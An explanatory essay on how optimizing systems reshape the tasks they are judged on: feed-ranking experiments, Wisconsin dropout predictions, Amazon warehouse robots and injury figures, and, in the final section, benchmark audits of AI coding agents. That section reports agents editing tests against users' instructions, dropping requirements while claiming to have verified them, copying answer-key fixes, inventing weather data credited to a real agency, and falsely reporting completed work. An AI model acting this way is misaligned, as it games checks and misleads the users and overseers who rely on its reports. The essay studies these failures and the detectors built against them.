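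The experiment found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, or news knowledge, even though one algorithm was designed to increase news knowledge. With ten planned outcomes, a single result at the 5 percent significance level would be weak evidence by itself. It is more convincing because Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size on X, and an earlier experiment in which people were asked to subscribe to opposing news sources had found an effect of about 1 point.

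A study that compared only two groups' final answers would need about 21,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.027 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues needed fewer because they also surveyed people at the start and looked at how each group had changed. A news site that surveys 500 readers in a holdout and finds no difference has ruled out only large effects.

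In the study, people using the new algorithms spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. X's own ranking apparently didn't maximize engagement, even though its feed was built for engagement. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a deployed system has already found every way of changing its users that would raise its score.

The effect of switching feeds can also depend on the direction of the switch. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on moved users' views on some issues in a conservative direction but had no effect on affective polarization. Turning it off did not move views back, partly because users kept following conservative activists they had found through the algorithm.

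The Facebook and Instagram experiments altered feeds that people had already used for years, which may help explain their null results. If most of the influence happens early and then persists, removing the algorithm will have little effect, and a holdout of existing users will understate what the system has done. A better test would randomly assign people to a feed with or without the algorithm when they join.

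The evidence so far suggests that changes to a feed can shift political attitudes a little, and that the effect depends on what is changed. There is less evidence about tastes, because in most of these experiments researchers asked people about politics. An operator could make its readers much more predictable without altering how they feel about either party.

### Producers adapt too

A ranking system also influences the people whose work it ranks. American law schools reorganized their admissions and teaching around a magazine's formula, and people who write for a feed have similar reasons to adjust. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that provoked comments and reactions. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had then risen from half to 80 percent, and it attributed the shift to the new algorithm, according to an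 internal Facebook document that *The Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021.

This is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, without a comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments on users. But those experiments couldn't have detected such a shift, because everyone on Facebook, whatever feed an experimenter gave them, was choosing from posts that the parties had already made more negative.

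Suppose the news site launches its new recommender to 90 percent of readers and keeps the old one for a holdout of 10 percent. Before launch, 10 percent of its headlines are sensational, and the old recommender shows them in that proportion. The new one shows them twice as often as they occur. Writers notice which stories do well, and within a year 25 percent of headlines are sensational. Sensational headlines now make up 50 percent of what readers with the new recommender see and 25 percent of what the holdout sees.

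Let Y(m, s) be the percentage that readers see with model m and supply of stories s. The total effect splits into two parts:

Y(new, new) − Y(old, old) = [Y(new, new) − Y(old, new)] + [Y(old, new) − Y(old, old)]

The first bracket is 50 − 25, or 25 points, and a user-level experiment measures it correctly. The second is 25 − 10, or 15 points, and the experiment can't measure it, because both groups read stories from the same writers. If writers went on adapting until every headline was sensational, the figure would be 100 percent in both groups. The experiment would then show no effect, although the recommender had raised the figure by 90 points.

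The definition of performative power can cover a system's influence on producers if the evaluator treats them as the units. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a video site whose creators change the length, type or description of their videos to rank higher. To measure this, the evaluator needs a dated sample of what producers made before launch and a comparison group of producers who have little to gain from the ranking. A news site might compare staff who write for its recommended page with staff who write only for its printed edition, though the second group may copy the first.

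Producers can also respond by making less. Agarwal and Sen suggest that lost traffic could weaken publishers' incentive to write the pages that Google's summaries depend on. Their experiment couldn't measure this, because a few hundred people having an extension installed wouldn't change a publisher's plans.

Stray and colleagues expect adaptation to strengthen the effect they measured. If a whole platform rewarded constructive posts, journalists and politicians might write more of them, and users who became less polarized might share less polarizing material. Their 1.5-point result would then understate what a platform could achieve. This is plausible, but producers might instead learn to imitate whatever the classifier counts as constructive.

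### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System was meant to influence people, whereas the systems described so far do so as a side effect of ranking things for them. Starting in 2012, it predicted whether each public school student in grades 5 to 8 would finish high school on time, using more than 40 facts about the student. School counsellors used the predictions to decide which incoming students to help first.

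In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined nearly a decade of records on more than 200,000 students. The risk predictions sorted students well. About 97 percent of those rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70 percent of those rated high-risk and around 90 percent statewide.

The accuracy of the warnings doesn't show whether they helped. If a warning led someone to prevent the predicted outcome, it would look wrong afterward, just as a collision alarm does when the driver brakes in time. A system that sorted cases accurately year after year may therefore have changed very little.

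To estimate the system's influence, the researchers compared students just on either side of the cutoff for the high-risk label. The label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 percent, so the warnings may have helped a lot or not at all. The result was still inconclusive when the researchers looked only at schools that actively used the system.

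Interference could affect this estimate too. A counsellor who spends more time on students just inside the high-risk group may have less for those just outside it. The gap at the cutoff would then include the second group's loss as well as the first group's gain, and would overstate the benefit to the school as a whole.

Assigning whole schools avoids that problem. In 2014, the US Department of Education ran a trial in 73 schools with roughly 38,000 students across three Midwestern states, and assigned about half the schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the trial found no effect on suspensions or low grades. A year is too short to learn much about graduation, and many schools had trouble putting the system into use.

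The label could also have done harm. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, a former student who thought her schools had probably considered her high-risk. "You're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them," she said of the system. If a label brought some students extra help and led teachers to expect less of others, the estimate at the cutoff would combine both effects and might be near zero.

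According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores and never systematically recorded what they did in response. Without that record, nobody can tell whether schools ignored the warnings or responded with help that didn't work, so even a precise estimate would have left the state unsure what to fix.

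## Judging automation when the workplace is rebuilt around it

Wisconsin gave its schools a list of predictions and left the schools as they were. A company that installs robots often rebuilds the workplace too, so much less stays the same for an evaluator to compare. Amazon's warehouses are the best-known case. Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and had more than one million robots by October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026).

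### How robots changed picking

In a traditional Amazon warehouse, a worker called a picker walks the aisles, finds each item a customer has ordered and takes it off the shelf. One former picker told GeekWire that he used to walk 20 miles a night. In a robotic warehouse, the same order goes through these steps:

1. A worker called a stower puts incoming goods into tall, movable shelves and scans each item's location.
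2. When an order arrives, an algorithm decides which copy of the item to use, and from which shelf.
3. A wheeled robot carries the whole shelf to a picker's station.
4. The picker takes the item, turns, and puts it in a bin. Another shelf arrives.
5. The bin goes to a third worker, who packs the order.

The building changes as well. In the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon robots speed customer orders but may lead to fewer workers* (2014), an Amazon executive said that robotic warehouses held 50 percent more stock because they no longer needed wide aisles for people. The robots had cut the time to process an order from well over an hour to as little as 13 minutes.

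The picker no longer walks or searches, but spends the whole shift reaching, turning and placing, which makes the hourly rate hard to interpret. Robots are commonly said to have raised a picker's target from about 100 items an hour to 300 or 400. Nicholas Anway, a Harvard law student, repeats this figure and credits *The New York Times*, where it comes from a 2019 article by the labour reporter Noam Scheiber. International Viewpoint's *Giving Amazon's Side of the Story*, a hostile review of that article, quotes Scheiber's account of his research, which was a few hours at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse with a press chaperone. The figure is therefore a journalist's summary, not a timed comparison of the same warehouse before and after robots.

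Other evidence supports the higher number better than the lower one. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour and health committee (HELP), cites four pickers in robotic warehouses who gave their targets as 350 to 450 items an hour. An internal Amazon study quoted in the report found that pickers averaged 2,398 items in a ten-hour shift, or about 266 an hour after breaks. Workers' online posts describe rates two to three times those in traditional warehouses. Two to three times is probably a safer estimate of the change than three to four times.

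Amazon denies setting fixed quotas and says it bases its expectations on what the team at a site is achieving in a given week, adjusted for the season. A target set this way rises when new machines or more pressure make everyone faster, so a picker who meets it every year will seem to be doing the same job equally well, and only dated records of what the job involved would show that it had changed.

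### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared injuries at robotic and traditional Amazon warehouses in a 2025 study in the journal *ILR Review*. Their data covered more than 140 American sites from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Robotic sites had about 40 percent fewer severe injuries and 77 percent more non-severe ones.

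George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* describes severe injuries as those that made people miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries were mostly sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems, after which people often moved to lighter duties but kept working.

Whether the total rises or falls depends on how common each type was to begin with. If a traditional warehouse has S severe and M minor injuries a year, the two percentages imply a change of −0.40S + 0.77M, so the total rises whenever M is more than about 0.52 times S. A warehouse with 100 of each would go from 200 injuries to 237. An evaluator who counts all injuries equally would conclude that the robots had made the warehouse more dangerous, but one who counts each severe injury as two minor ones would conclude the opposite, because the weighted total would fall from 300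 to 297. An evaluator who chooses the weights after seeing the results could therefore reach either conclusion.

This also explains an apparent contradiction. Anway quotes a finding from the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, that robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, over 54 percent more than other sites. The coalition counts injuries that put people on light duty as "serious", but Burtch and colleagues would call most of those non-severe. "Serious" injuries can therefore be more common at robotic sites while "severe" ones are rarer.

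Another weakness of defining severity by missed work is that management can affect which injuries count as severe. A strained back counts as severe if the worker stays home, but not if the warehouse finds them a desk job. Suppose robotic sites had more light jobs to offer, and this moved 40 people in the example from severe to minor. That would account for the whole fall in severe injuries and just over half of the rise in minor ones, without any change in the injuries themselves, but it would leave the other 37 additional minor injuries unexplained.

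Amazon didn't choose at random which warehouses would get robots, so the two kinds of site may differ in other ways. According to the Senate report, the warehouses that may use robots to manage stock are those for smaller items, while others handle bulky goods. Lighter goods could explain some of the fall in severe injuries, but they are a poor explanation for the rise in minor ones. The timing suggests that pace was responsible for that rise. Minor injuries at robotic sites rose most sharply around Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays, when there were far more orders but the building and its robots were unchanged. However, the company also takes on seasonal staff at those times, and new workers may get hurt more often.

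The posts that the researchers collected from Amazon workers are consistent with this. People at robotic sites judged the same job by two standards. They called the work "not physically exhausting" and better than at older warehouses, but some also described burnout or "zoning out".

Injury logs miss some of the harm. In a University of Illinois Chicago survey reported by Fortune (2023), 69 percent of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion from the job. People in pain may have been more likely to answer the survey, so the true share could be lower. But a worker who stays home unpaid without reporting an injury won't appear in either of the study's categories.

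### Amazon and the Senate committee

Amazon and its critics mostly agree on the numbers the company reports to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, but disagree about which ones to compare. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) gives the following figures for Amazon's US warehouse and delivery sites, robotic or not.

| Injuries per 100 full-time workers | 2020 | 2024 |
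|---|---|---|
| Missed work | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Light duty | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Other injuries needing more than first aid | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total | 6.6 | 6.0 |

Missed-work injuries fell by more than half, light-duty injuries rose by about a third, and the total hardly changed. The Nation (2024) observed that one of Amazon's safety reports highlighted the missed-work rate and left out the light-duty rate. The coalition adds the two together as "serious" injuries, which makes Amazon's record look worse because the combined figure doesn't show the shift toward injuries that people can work through.

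Amazon's own latest figures are better, with its worldwide rate of injuries needing more than first aid falling by 43 percent from 2019 to 2025, and its rate of injuries causing missed work by 70 percent. Starting from 2019 makes the improvement look larger. According to the Senate report, the injury rate in Amazon's American warehouses was 24 percent higher that year than in 2017, so part of the improvement reverses a recent rise.

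The comparison group makes as much difference as the starting year. In 2023, Amazon's warehouses had 6.5 injuries per 100 workers. The average was 4.8 for all American warehouses and 5.4 for those with at least 1,000 employees. Amazon prefers the second benchmark because its warehouses have 1,400 employees on average. But only 40 percent of them have 1,000 or more, and Amazon employs nearly 80 percent of workers in American warehouses that large, so the benchmark mostly reflects Amazon's own injury rate. Committee staff recalculated the average without Amazon and found that Amazon's rate was nearly double that of other warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023.

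A building's category can also change. In 2021, Amazon began to report 393 sites as courier facilities instead of warehouses, though the Strategic Organizing Center found no change in the work done there. In 2023, Amazon's courier sites had 6.3 injuries per 100 workers, which was 35 percent below the courier industry's average of 9.7 but 31 percent above the warehouse average. The new label may well be more accurate, since many of these sites prepare packages for delivery. But it also changes the benchmark, so any improvement that comes from the relabeling belongs on a separate line in an evaluation.

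Amazon says its overall injury rate and missed-work rate in 2022 were both lower at robotic sites than at others. This conflicts with a large rise in minor injuries, unless the company had improved its robotic sites since 2020 or the comparison reflects the lighter goods those sites handle. A single year's averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Amazon's main argument against the committee is that speed can't be causing injuries, because deliveries got faster from 2019 to 2023 while injury rates fell. The company attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers and cutting out steps. If that is right, the trend is weak evidence in the dispute, which has to be settled with evidence from picking itself, because a package can arrive sooner without anyone picking faster.

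In 2021, an internal Amazon team called Project Elderwand estimated that limiting pickers at robotic sites to 1,940 items a shift would reduce their risk of musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, joints, tendons and nerves) by 19 percent. The average picker was handling 2,398. The team proposed software that would make pickers take a break if they worked too fast. Amazon says that it ran a pilot and that the breaks were ineffective. But the team had written in its plan that the pilot was too small to test the effect on injuries, and an Amazon witness later testified that the software had failed to enforce the limit. The pilot therefore didn't show whether a slower pace would reduce injuries.

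### When software plans the route

A company can change a job with software alone. UPS drivers used to adjust a standard order of stops using what they knew about the neighbourhood. In the 2010s, the company introduced ORION, a program that calculates the order for each driver every day. UPS estimated that using ORION on about 55,000 American routes would cut driving by 100 million miles a year. If each driver works about 250 days a year, that is roughly seven miles per driver per day.

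Much of this looks like a learning gain, because the customers and streets were the same and a shorter route is better by both the old standard and the new one. But the driver's job also changed from planning a route to following one, and miles driven don't measure whether that made it harder. The work got lighter if the company used the saved time to send drivers home earlier, but if it added stops, they lifted more packages in the same shift. An evaluator would need stops, hours and injuries per driver from before and after the change.

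Regulators have paid more attention to such questions lately. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, has urged OSHA to evaluate whether its efforts protect warehouse and delivery workers from ergonomic hazards, such as repeated lifting and awkward postures. Planning software may also fail because of the people it plans for. *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes an AI scheduling system that reportedly failed in Amazon's warehouses and caused trouble with managers.

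### Tomatoes bred for a machine

Engineers were changing work to suit machines long before they had software. Until the 1960s, Californian farmworkers picked tomatoes for canning by hand and went over each field several times as the fruit ripened. Engineers were then far from able to build a machine that could recognize a ripe tomato and pick it gently. At the University of California, Davis, the engineer Coby Lorenzen instead developed a harvester that cut down the whole plant and shook off the fruit, while the plant breeder Jack Hanna developed a tomato that could survive it. The new tomatoes were firm, came off the vine easily and ripened at about the same time. Farmers rearranged their fields to suit the machine, and workers rode on it to remove dirt and green fruit.

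The political theorist Langdon Winner describes the results in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). The tomato harvester cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. It was too expensive for small farms, and the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even as the harvest grew. By the late 1970s, an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Winner also calls the new tomatoes less tasty.

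By cost per ton, the harvester was a success. It did badly on flavour, farm jobs and the survival of small growers, which some people had also wanted from tomato farming. Canners might reply that flavour matters less in ketchup. The harvester wasn't the only cause of the lost jobs, because the US government ended its guest-worker programme for Mexican farmworkers in 1964, and growers would have had to change something anyway.

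In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), the philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the word **enveloping** to mean fitting the surroundings to what a machine can do. The term comes from industrial robotics, where an envelope is the space within which a robot can operate. His example is the dishwasher. Engineers built a box in which spraying hot water is enough to clean plates, rather than a robot that washes them at the sink as a person would, and people learned to load the box.

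Floridi worries that people who live with capable but rigid machines may end up doing the adapting. He compares the situation to a couple in which one partner is hard-working but completely inflexible and the other is flexible but lazy. The flexible partner does all the adjusting, so the inflexible one shapes the relationship without intending to.

Amazon's early robots needed a workspace built closely around them. *As Robots Take Over Warehousing, Workers Pushed to Adapt* (O'Brien, 2019) describes machines that followed bar codes along mapped routes behind a chain-link fence. When a toy fell off a shelf or the robots got into a traffic jam, a worker put on a belt that made nearby robots stop and went in to fix the problem. Newer robots need fewer such accommodations. Amazon's Proteus, for example, moves heavy carts in the same space as employees.

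Choosing where driverless vehicles operate is different from changing the roads to suit them. Waymo has mapped cities in detail before offering driverless rides there. Mapping doesn't alter the streets, but a safety record from mapped areas shows only how the cars perform in such areas. China went further in 2024, choosing 20 cities to pilot roads with sensors and communications equipment for connected vehicles. That equipment may account for some of a car's performance on those roads.

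Enveloping, or adapting the surroundings to suit a machine, is a legitimate way to make the machine work. Trains need rails, and being unable to cross a field doesn't make them worse trains. But it is a mistake to credit the machine alone with what it and its surroundings achieve together, or to ignore the cost of the surroundings.

### Scoring both arrangements on both standards

A company usually can't rebuild a randomly chosen half of a warehouse and leave the other half unchanged for comparison. The next best option is to compare a converted warehouse with similar ones the company hasn't converted yet, over the same months, including peak weeks.

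The safest approach is to score both the old and new arrangements by both standards. The following figures are invented, except for the percentage changes in injuries, which match those Burtch and colleagues found. Before the robots, the company judged its warehouse by the whole staff's output and by all injuries needing more than first aid. Afterward, it judged pickers by their hourly rate and safety by missed work.

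| | Walking warehouse | Robotic warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| New standard: items per hour of picking | 100 | 300 |
| New standard: missed-work injuries per 100 workers | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Old standard: items per hour of everyone's work | 60 | 80 |
| Old standard: all injuries per 100 workers | 6.0 | 7.1 |

By the new standard, the robots tripled productivity and made the work much safer, while by the old one they raised productivity by a third and made each worker's job somewhat riskier. All four results are true, but a company that reported only the first two would have changed how it judged the robots when it rebuilt the workplace.

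Productivity rose much less by the old standard because some of the work had moved to other people. Suppose two warehouses each handle 12,000 items an hour. The one where pickers walk to the shelves needs 120 pickers and 80 other staff. The robotic one needs only 40 pickers but 110 other staff, because people have to load the shelves in the way the robots require, supply the stations, pick up fallen goods and repair the machines. An evaluator should list every task in the old process and find out who does it now, including contractors and customers. Payroll records will show most of the new jobs. The list should also include tasks that nobody does any more and note whether anyone misses them.

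Such a list also affects the injury figures. The robotic warehouse has more injuries per 100 workers but fewer workers, so its yearly total falls from 12 to about 11. A job applicant would want to know the rate, and a regulator might care about the total. If the company moved its most dangerous tasks to a contractor, both figures could improve without anyone becoming safer.

If nobody measured the old warehouse by the new standard, or the new warehouse by the old one, the evaluator may be able to fill the gap from old timesheets and injury logs. If the logs don't distinguish missed work from light duty, the evaluator should leave that cell of the table empty, because a guess would hide what the table is meant to show.

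The remaining step is to test the machine in surroundings that nobody has adapted, or to remove the adaptations one at a time in a test area. For a warehouse robot, the evaluator might first remove the fence, then the codes on the floor, then the attendant who picks up fallen goods, recording each time how much performance drops and how often a person has to step in. For the tomato harvester, a field of the old soft tomatoes would have been a sufficient test. The machine would have crushed many of them and picked the rest whether they were ripe or not.

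A company may still have reason to keep a machine after a poor result. The result shows which adaptations the machine's performance depends on, and so what the company must build, pay for and maintain at each new site. It also shows what could go wrong. O'Brien describes an Amazon executive who was explaining a crate-stacking robotic arm when the crates began to topple. A worker stopped the machine, found a weakness in the pallet, adjusted the stack and restarted the arm. The executive praised the worker's quick thinking. Someone reading only a log of the arm's output would have credited the robot with the whole stack.

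### Who changed the task?

One objection is that managers and engineers, not robots or any other optimizer, removed the aisles, set the targets and decided which injuries to publicize. Anway describes the timers and monitoring in Amazon's warehouses as "management choices, not technology". International Viewpoint objects that Scheiber, in suggesting the problem may lie less with Amazon than with technology itself, treats technology as if nobody were responsible for it. An essay from the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation, argues that Amazon workers fear the human designs behind the robots, not the robots themselves.

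The objection is right about the mechanism. A recommender can drive away unpredictable readers without anyone deciding that it should. But people decided to build a warehouse without aisles, and the robots would have moved shelves just as well with a target of 200 items an hour. Calling the result a steering gain by the robots would be wrong and would give managers an excuse for those decisions.

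The line isn't always so clear, because software makes some of the choices. *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (2023) describes the program that decides which items to pick from which shelves. The key measure is how far the robots travel per item, and a new version of the program reduced that distance. If the best shelf for the robot holds the item at ankle height, a program that counts only distance will still send that shelf, and the picker will have to bend. The program's objective can therefore affect workers' bodies without anyone having chosen that effect. Amazon says that it now also uses algorithms that direct work to the area between the shoulder and mid-thigh, and that these have reduced the cumulative force on workers' lower backs by an average of 5 percent.

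The best reply to the objection is to evaluate the whole organization. A company that tries different layouts, programs and targets, and keeps those that raise its output, is selecting actions by their score. An evaluator who examined only the robots would find that they carry shelves reliably and don't injure workers' wrists. The injuries come from the combination of robots, stations and targets, so the evaluation has to cover all three. The investigative news outlet Reveal obtained Amazon records showing that serious injuries were more frequent at robotic warehouses than at others between 2016 and 2019. According to *Amazon's 'Safe' New Robot Won't Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*, this suggests that the robots led managers to raise quotas. The robots may not have forced managers to do so, but they made higher quotas possible.

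Widening the evaluation can make the idea of an optimizer changing its task too broad to be useful. If every company counts as an optimizer, every reorganization becomes an example. An evaluator can avoid this by recording whether a manager, an engineer, or a program following its objective made each change. This record also helps in choosing a remedy, because replacing the software won't lower a target set by a manager, and a program that ignores where the shelf is will keep doing so under new management.

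These causes can sometimes be separated by changing one and leaving the rest alone. Amazon came close to this in 2020, when it kept its robots but stopped disciplining workers for slowness during the pandemic and gave them more time off. Its warehouses' injury rate fell from 9.0 per 100 workers in 2019 to 6.6 in 2020, then rose to 7.6 in 2021. An internal team, Project Soteria, found that both policies had reduced the risk of injury and asked the company to keep them. Senior leaders refused, citing productivity and on-time delivery.

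Amazon says its economists later found flaws in the Soteria analysis. It also cites a Washington state judge who ruled, after six weeks of testimony, that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. Much else about the warehouses was unusual in 2020, so the fall in injuries is suggestive at best. A proper test would keep the robots but limit pickers to 1,940 items a shift for a year, at enough warehouses to detect a change in injuries of every kind. If injuries fell there but not at similar warehouses without the limit, the targets would be at least part of the cause. Otherwise, the cause would more likely be the stations or the repetitive work that the robots left for people.

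## Checking software agents that can alter tests, requests or graders

A software agent is an AI system that edits files and runs programs for a user. It may be able to change its own test with a single command, whereas Amazon had to redesign whole buildings to change what a picker's job involved. A project's tests are usually files stored next to its code, so an agent with permission to edit the code can often edit the tests too. The agent may also be able to find the correct answer in the project's saved history or on a public website. If the grader is a language model that reads the agent's final report, the report's wording can affect the grade.

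### Four ways to pass without doing the task

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, collected examples of unearned passes from recordings of agents at work. Most of them take one of four forms:

- Weakening a test. A user told an agent that the tests were already up to date and that it should not modify them. The agent edited a test file anyway, including the results that the test expected.
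- Narrowing the request. A user asked for a version field that would default to "1.0". The project's existing tests expected it to be blank, so the agent left out the default and reported that it had verified every requirement.
- Using the answer key. An agent searched a project's history, found the change that had originally solved the problem, and submitted nearly identical code.
- Satisfying a lenient grader. A weather service refused an agent's request for past temperatures. The agent made up three, credited them to the Japan Meteorological Agency, and used one in an answer that passed.

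Whether a copied answer matters depends on what the result is for. A company that only wants its bug fixed may be happy with a copied fix, but someone who wants to know how the agent will handle a new bug, with no fix to copy, learns very little from it.

### How Luo and colleagues judge a pass

Luo and colleagues examine 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks and treat each pass as legitimate unless they find evidence against it. A simple program first flags suspicious events, such as a search of the project's history. A language model then reads the run and labels the pass as legitimate, unearned, or an unearned violation. A second model challenges that label, and a third settles any disagreement.

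A violation requires evidence that the agent knowingly used a specific way around the task, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. The invented temperature was a violation because the agent knew its request had failed and put the number in its graded answer. Another agent claimed that an article listed an artwork as number 17, although the page it had retrieved contained no list. The agent did not earn its pass, but this was not a violation because there was no evidence that the false claim had produced the pass.

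Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31, and the automated judges matched all 31 of those labels. This is limited evidence that the judges are accurate, because it leaves out the eight runs the researchers disagreed on, which are the ones a judge is most likely to get wrong.

The table shows results from SWE-bench Pro, in which agents change the code of real software projects. Anthropic's Fable models and OpenAI's GPT models attempted different samples of tasks with different tools, so only results for models from the same company are comparable.

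| Model | Tasks | Passed | Unearned | Earned passes, as a share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 19% |
| Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 73 | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 4 | 88% |

Each company's newer model did worse than its older one on the benchmark's own score but far better on earned passes. An agent that copied an answer might have been able to solve the problem without copying, so the last column is a minimum estimate of ability.

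Violations had risen before they fell. On tasks that all the compared models passed, the rate rose from 24 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for Fable 5, and from 2 percent for GPT-5.1 Codex to 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the later fall came from fewer agents taking answers from project histories. Luo and colleagues don't attribute this to better-behaved models, because they had not ensured that every model had the same access to those histories or to the internet. On the other four benchmarks, no model's violation rate exceeded 13 percent, so the opportunities for violations in a benchmark seem to matter as much as the model.

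### Repairing a task

Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks and retested them. In one task, removing the original fix from the project's history was enough to stop agents copying it. One of the task's settings also named the fix, but editing it would have changed nothing because the testing software never used that setting.

In another task, agents had to reconstruct a digital description of an industrial robot. Three models had each downloaded an existing description from a different place, so the researchers cut off internet access instead of blocking individual addresses. Each model then made three new attempts. Only one attempt passed, a legitimate one by Fable 5.

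The remaining case shows why repeating the old shortcut is not enough to test a repair. After the first repair, the recorded command no longer retrieved the protected material, but a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the system, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. The researchers removed the copy, and no agent reached the material in later attempts.

### What a detector misses

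*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,385 traces, or records of agents' runs, from 15 benchmarks. Its detector, HackDetect, uses a language model to check whether a benchmark left a shortcut open, whether the agent used it, and whether the result counted toward the score. HackDetect doesn't require evidence of intent, and it can flag a run in which the agent used no shortcut, as when the WildClawBench benchmark gave full marks to an empty submission.

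HackDetect flagged 331 of 494 passing runs on Frontier Science, a set of research problems, mostly because agents had found the source paper and copied its solution. It also flagged 24 of 36 runs on AutoLab. No other benchmark had a rate above 21.7 percent, and five sets of runs had no flags. Five of the sets contained only runs that someone had already picked out as suspicious, so their rates don't show how common the problem is.

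To test HackDetect, the researchers labelled 53 Frontier Science traces by hand. They found 38 copied solutions and 12 genuine ones. In the other three, the agent had used no tools and apparently remembered the answer, which HackDetect isn't meant to detect. HackDetect flagged 29 of the copied solutions and 2 of the genuine ones. Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 29 out of 31, or 0.94. Its recall, the share of copied solutions that it flagged, was 29 out of 38, or 0.76.

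HackDetect's recall was 0.76, so an evaluator can't treat an unflagged run as clean. Leaving aside the three remembered answers, it cleared 19 of the labelled runs, and 9 of those involved copying. If it performed equally well on all 494 runs, the true number of misleading passes was a little over 400 instead of 331. The recall figure is based on only 38 cases, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.87.

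Precision may also vary between benchmarks. HackDetect wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions on Frontier Science, but flagged none of the 820 traces in five other sets. An evaluator should hand-label a sample from each new benchmark, including runs that the detector cleared, before relying on either figure.

Shao and colleagues measure how much a shortcut adds to a score by subtracting the score without the shortcut from the score with it. In five cases where they had a fair comparison, the difference ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the 1.00 coming from the empty submission. In another case, an agent had to work out from data which variables caused which. The program that generated the data always listed causes before effects, and the agent raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639 by considering only earlier variables as possible causes. Nothing in its code looked improper.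 These five cases don't establish how large the inflation usually is.

### When an optimizer learns from a lenient grader

An agent that passes once by luck does limited harm, but the risk is greater when another program uses the passes to decide how the agent should behave in future. Prompt optimizers do this by running an agent on a batch of tasks, having a language model study the failures, and rewriting the agent's instructions.

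*GEPA-Curator* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trial of one such optimizer, GEPA, on tasks from the code-hosting site GitLab. Some tasks were vague, and the grader, also a language model, judged them inconsistently. In the tenth round, the optimizer added an instruction that when the target was unspecified, the agent should "perform a plausible generic action to fulfill the mechanical requirement of the task" instead of asking the user.

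One task was to clone a repository, which means copying a project to one's own computer. The agent had no terminal, so it looked up the command and reported that it had cloned the repository. The grader passed the agent on the grounds that it had no terminal. The score rose, although the agent was no more able to clone a repository than before. Yu and colleagues attribute that gain to unreliable grading. The trial doesn't establish that the new instruction caused the agent to look up the command instead of cloning the repository, but such passes can lead an optimizer to keep instructions that encourage them.

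An overall score can also rise while the agent gets worse at individual tasks. In a related trial, GEPA gave the agent an instruction to search exhaustively whenever a search found nothing. The agent solved 9 tasks in the batch instead of 8, so the optimizer kept the instruction. But the agent then failed to find a guide that it had previously reached in five steps, and used all 30 of its allowed steps looking.

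Yu and colleagues' remedy is a "curator", a language model that reviews each task's history and can leave out tasks with erratic grading. It can offer a past success as an example only if at least one other independent success supports it. With Claude Opus 5 as the optimizer, the curator raised success on unseen website tasks from 79.5 to 84.5 percent. A language model graded those tasks too, so some of the extra passes may also be unearned.

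### Tests that require what nobody asked for

Sometimes the metric and the task differ from the start. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a prompt that reads only "sort the records". The test accepts only descending order by a second field, which the prompt doesn't mention, so an agent that sorts the records sensibly in any other way fails.

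Their auditing agent examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major problems in 25.7 percent of them. Besides mismatched tests, the problems included wrong reference answers and missing software, such as a program that is required by the prompt but not installed. The rate ranged from 13.2 percent in mathematics to 42.2 percent in safety and alignment.

The true rate could be higher or lower, because the auditor reports some problems that people don't confirm and misses others. People checked 56 of its major findings and fully confirmed 73 percent, or 91 percent counting partial matches. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently listed 21 faults in their benchmark, and the auditor fully identified 14 of them. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified and named two of that benchmark's tasks as examples of unreliable grading. The auditor flagged both without seeing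 OpenAI's explanation.

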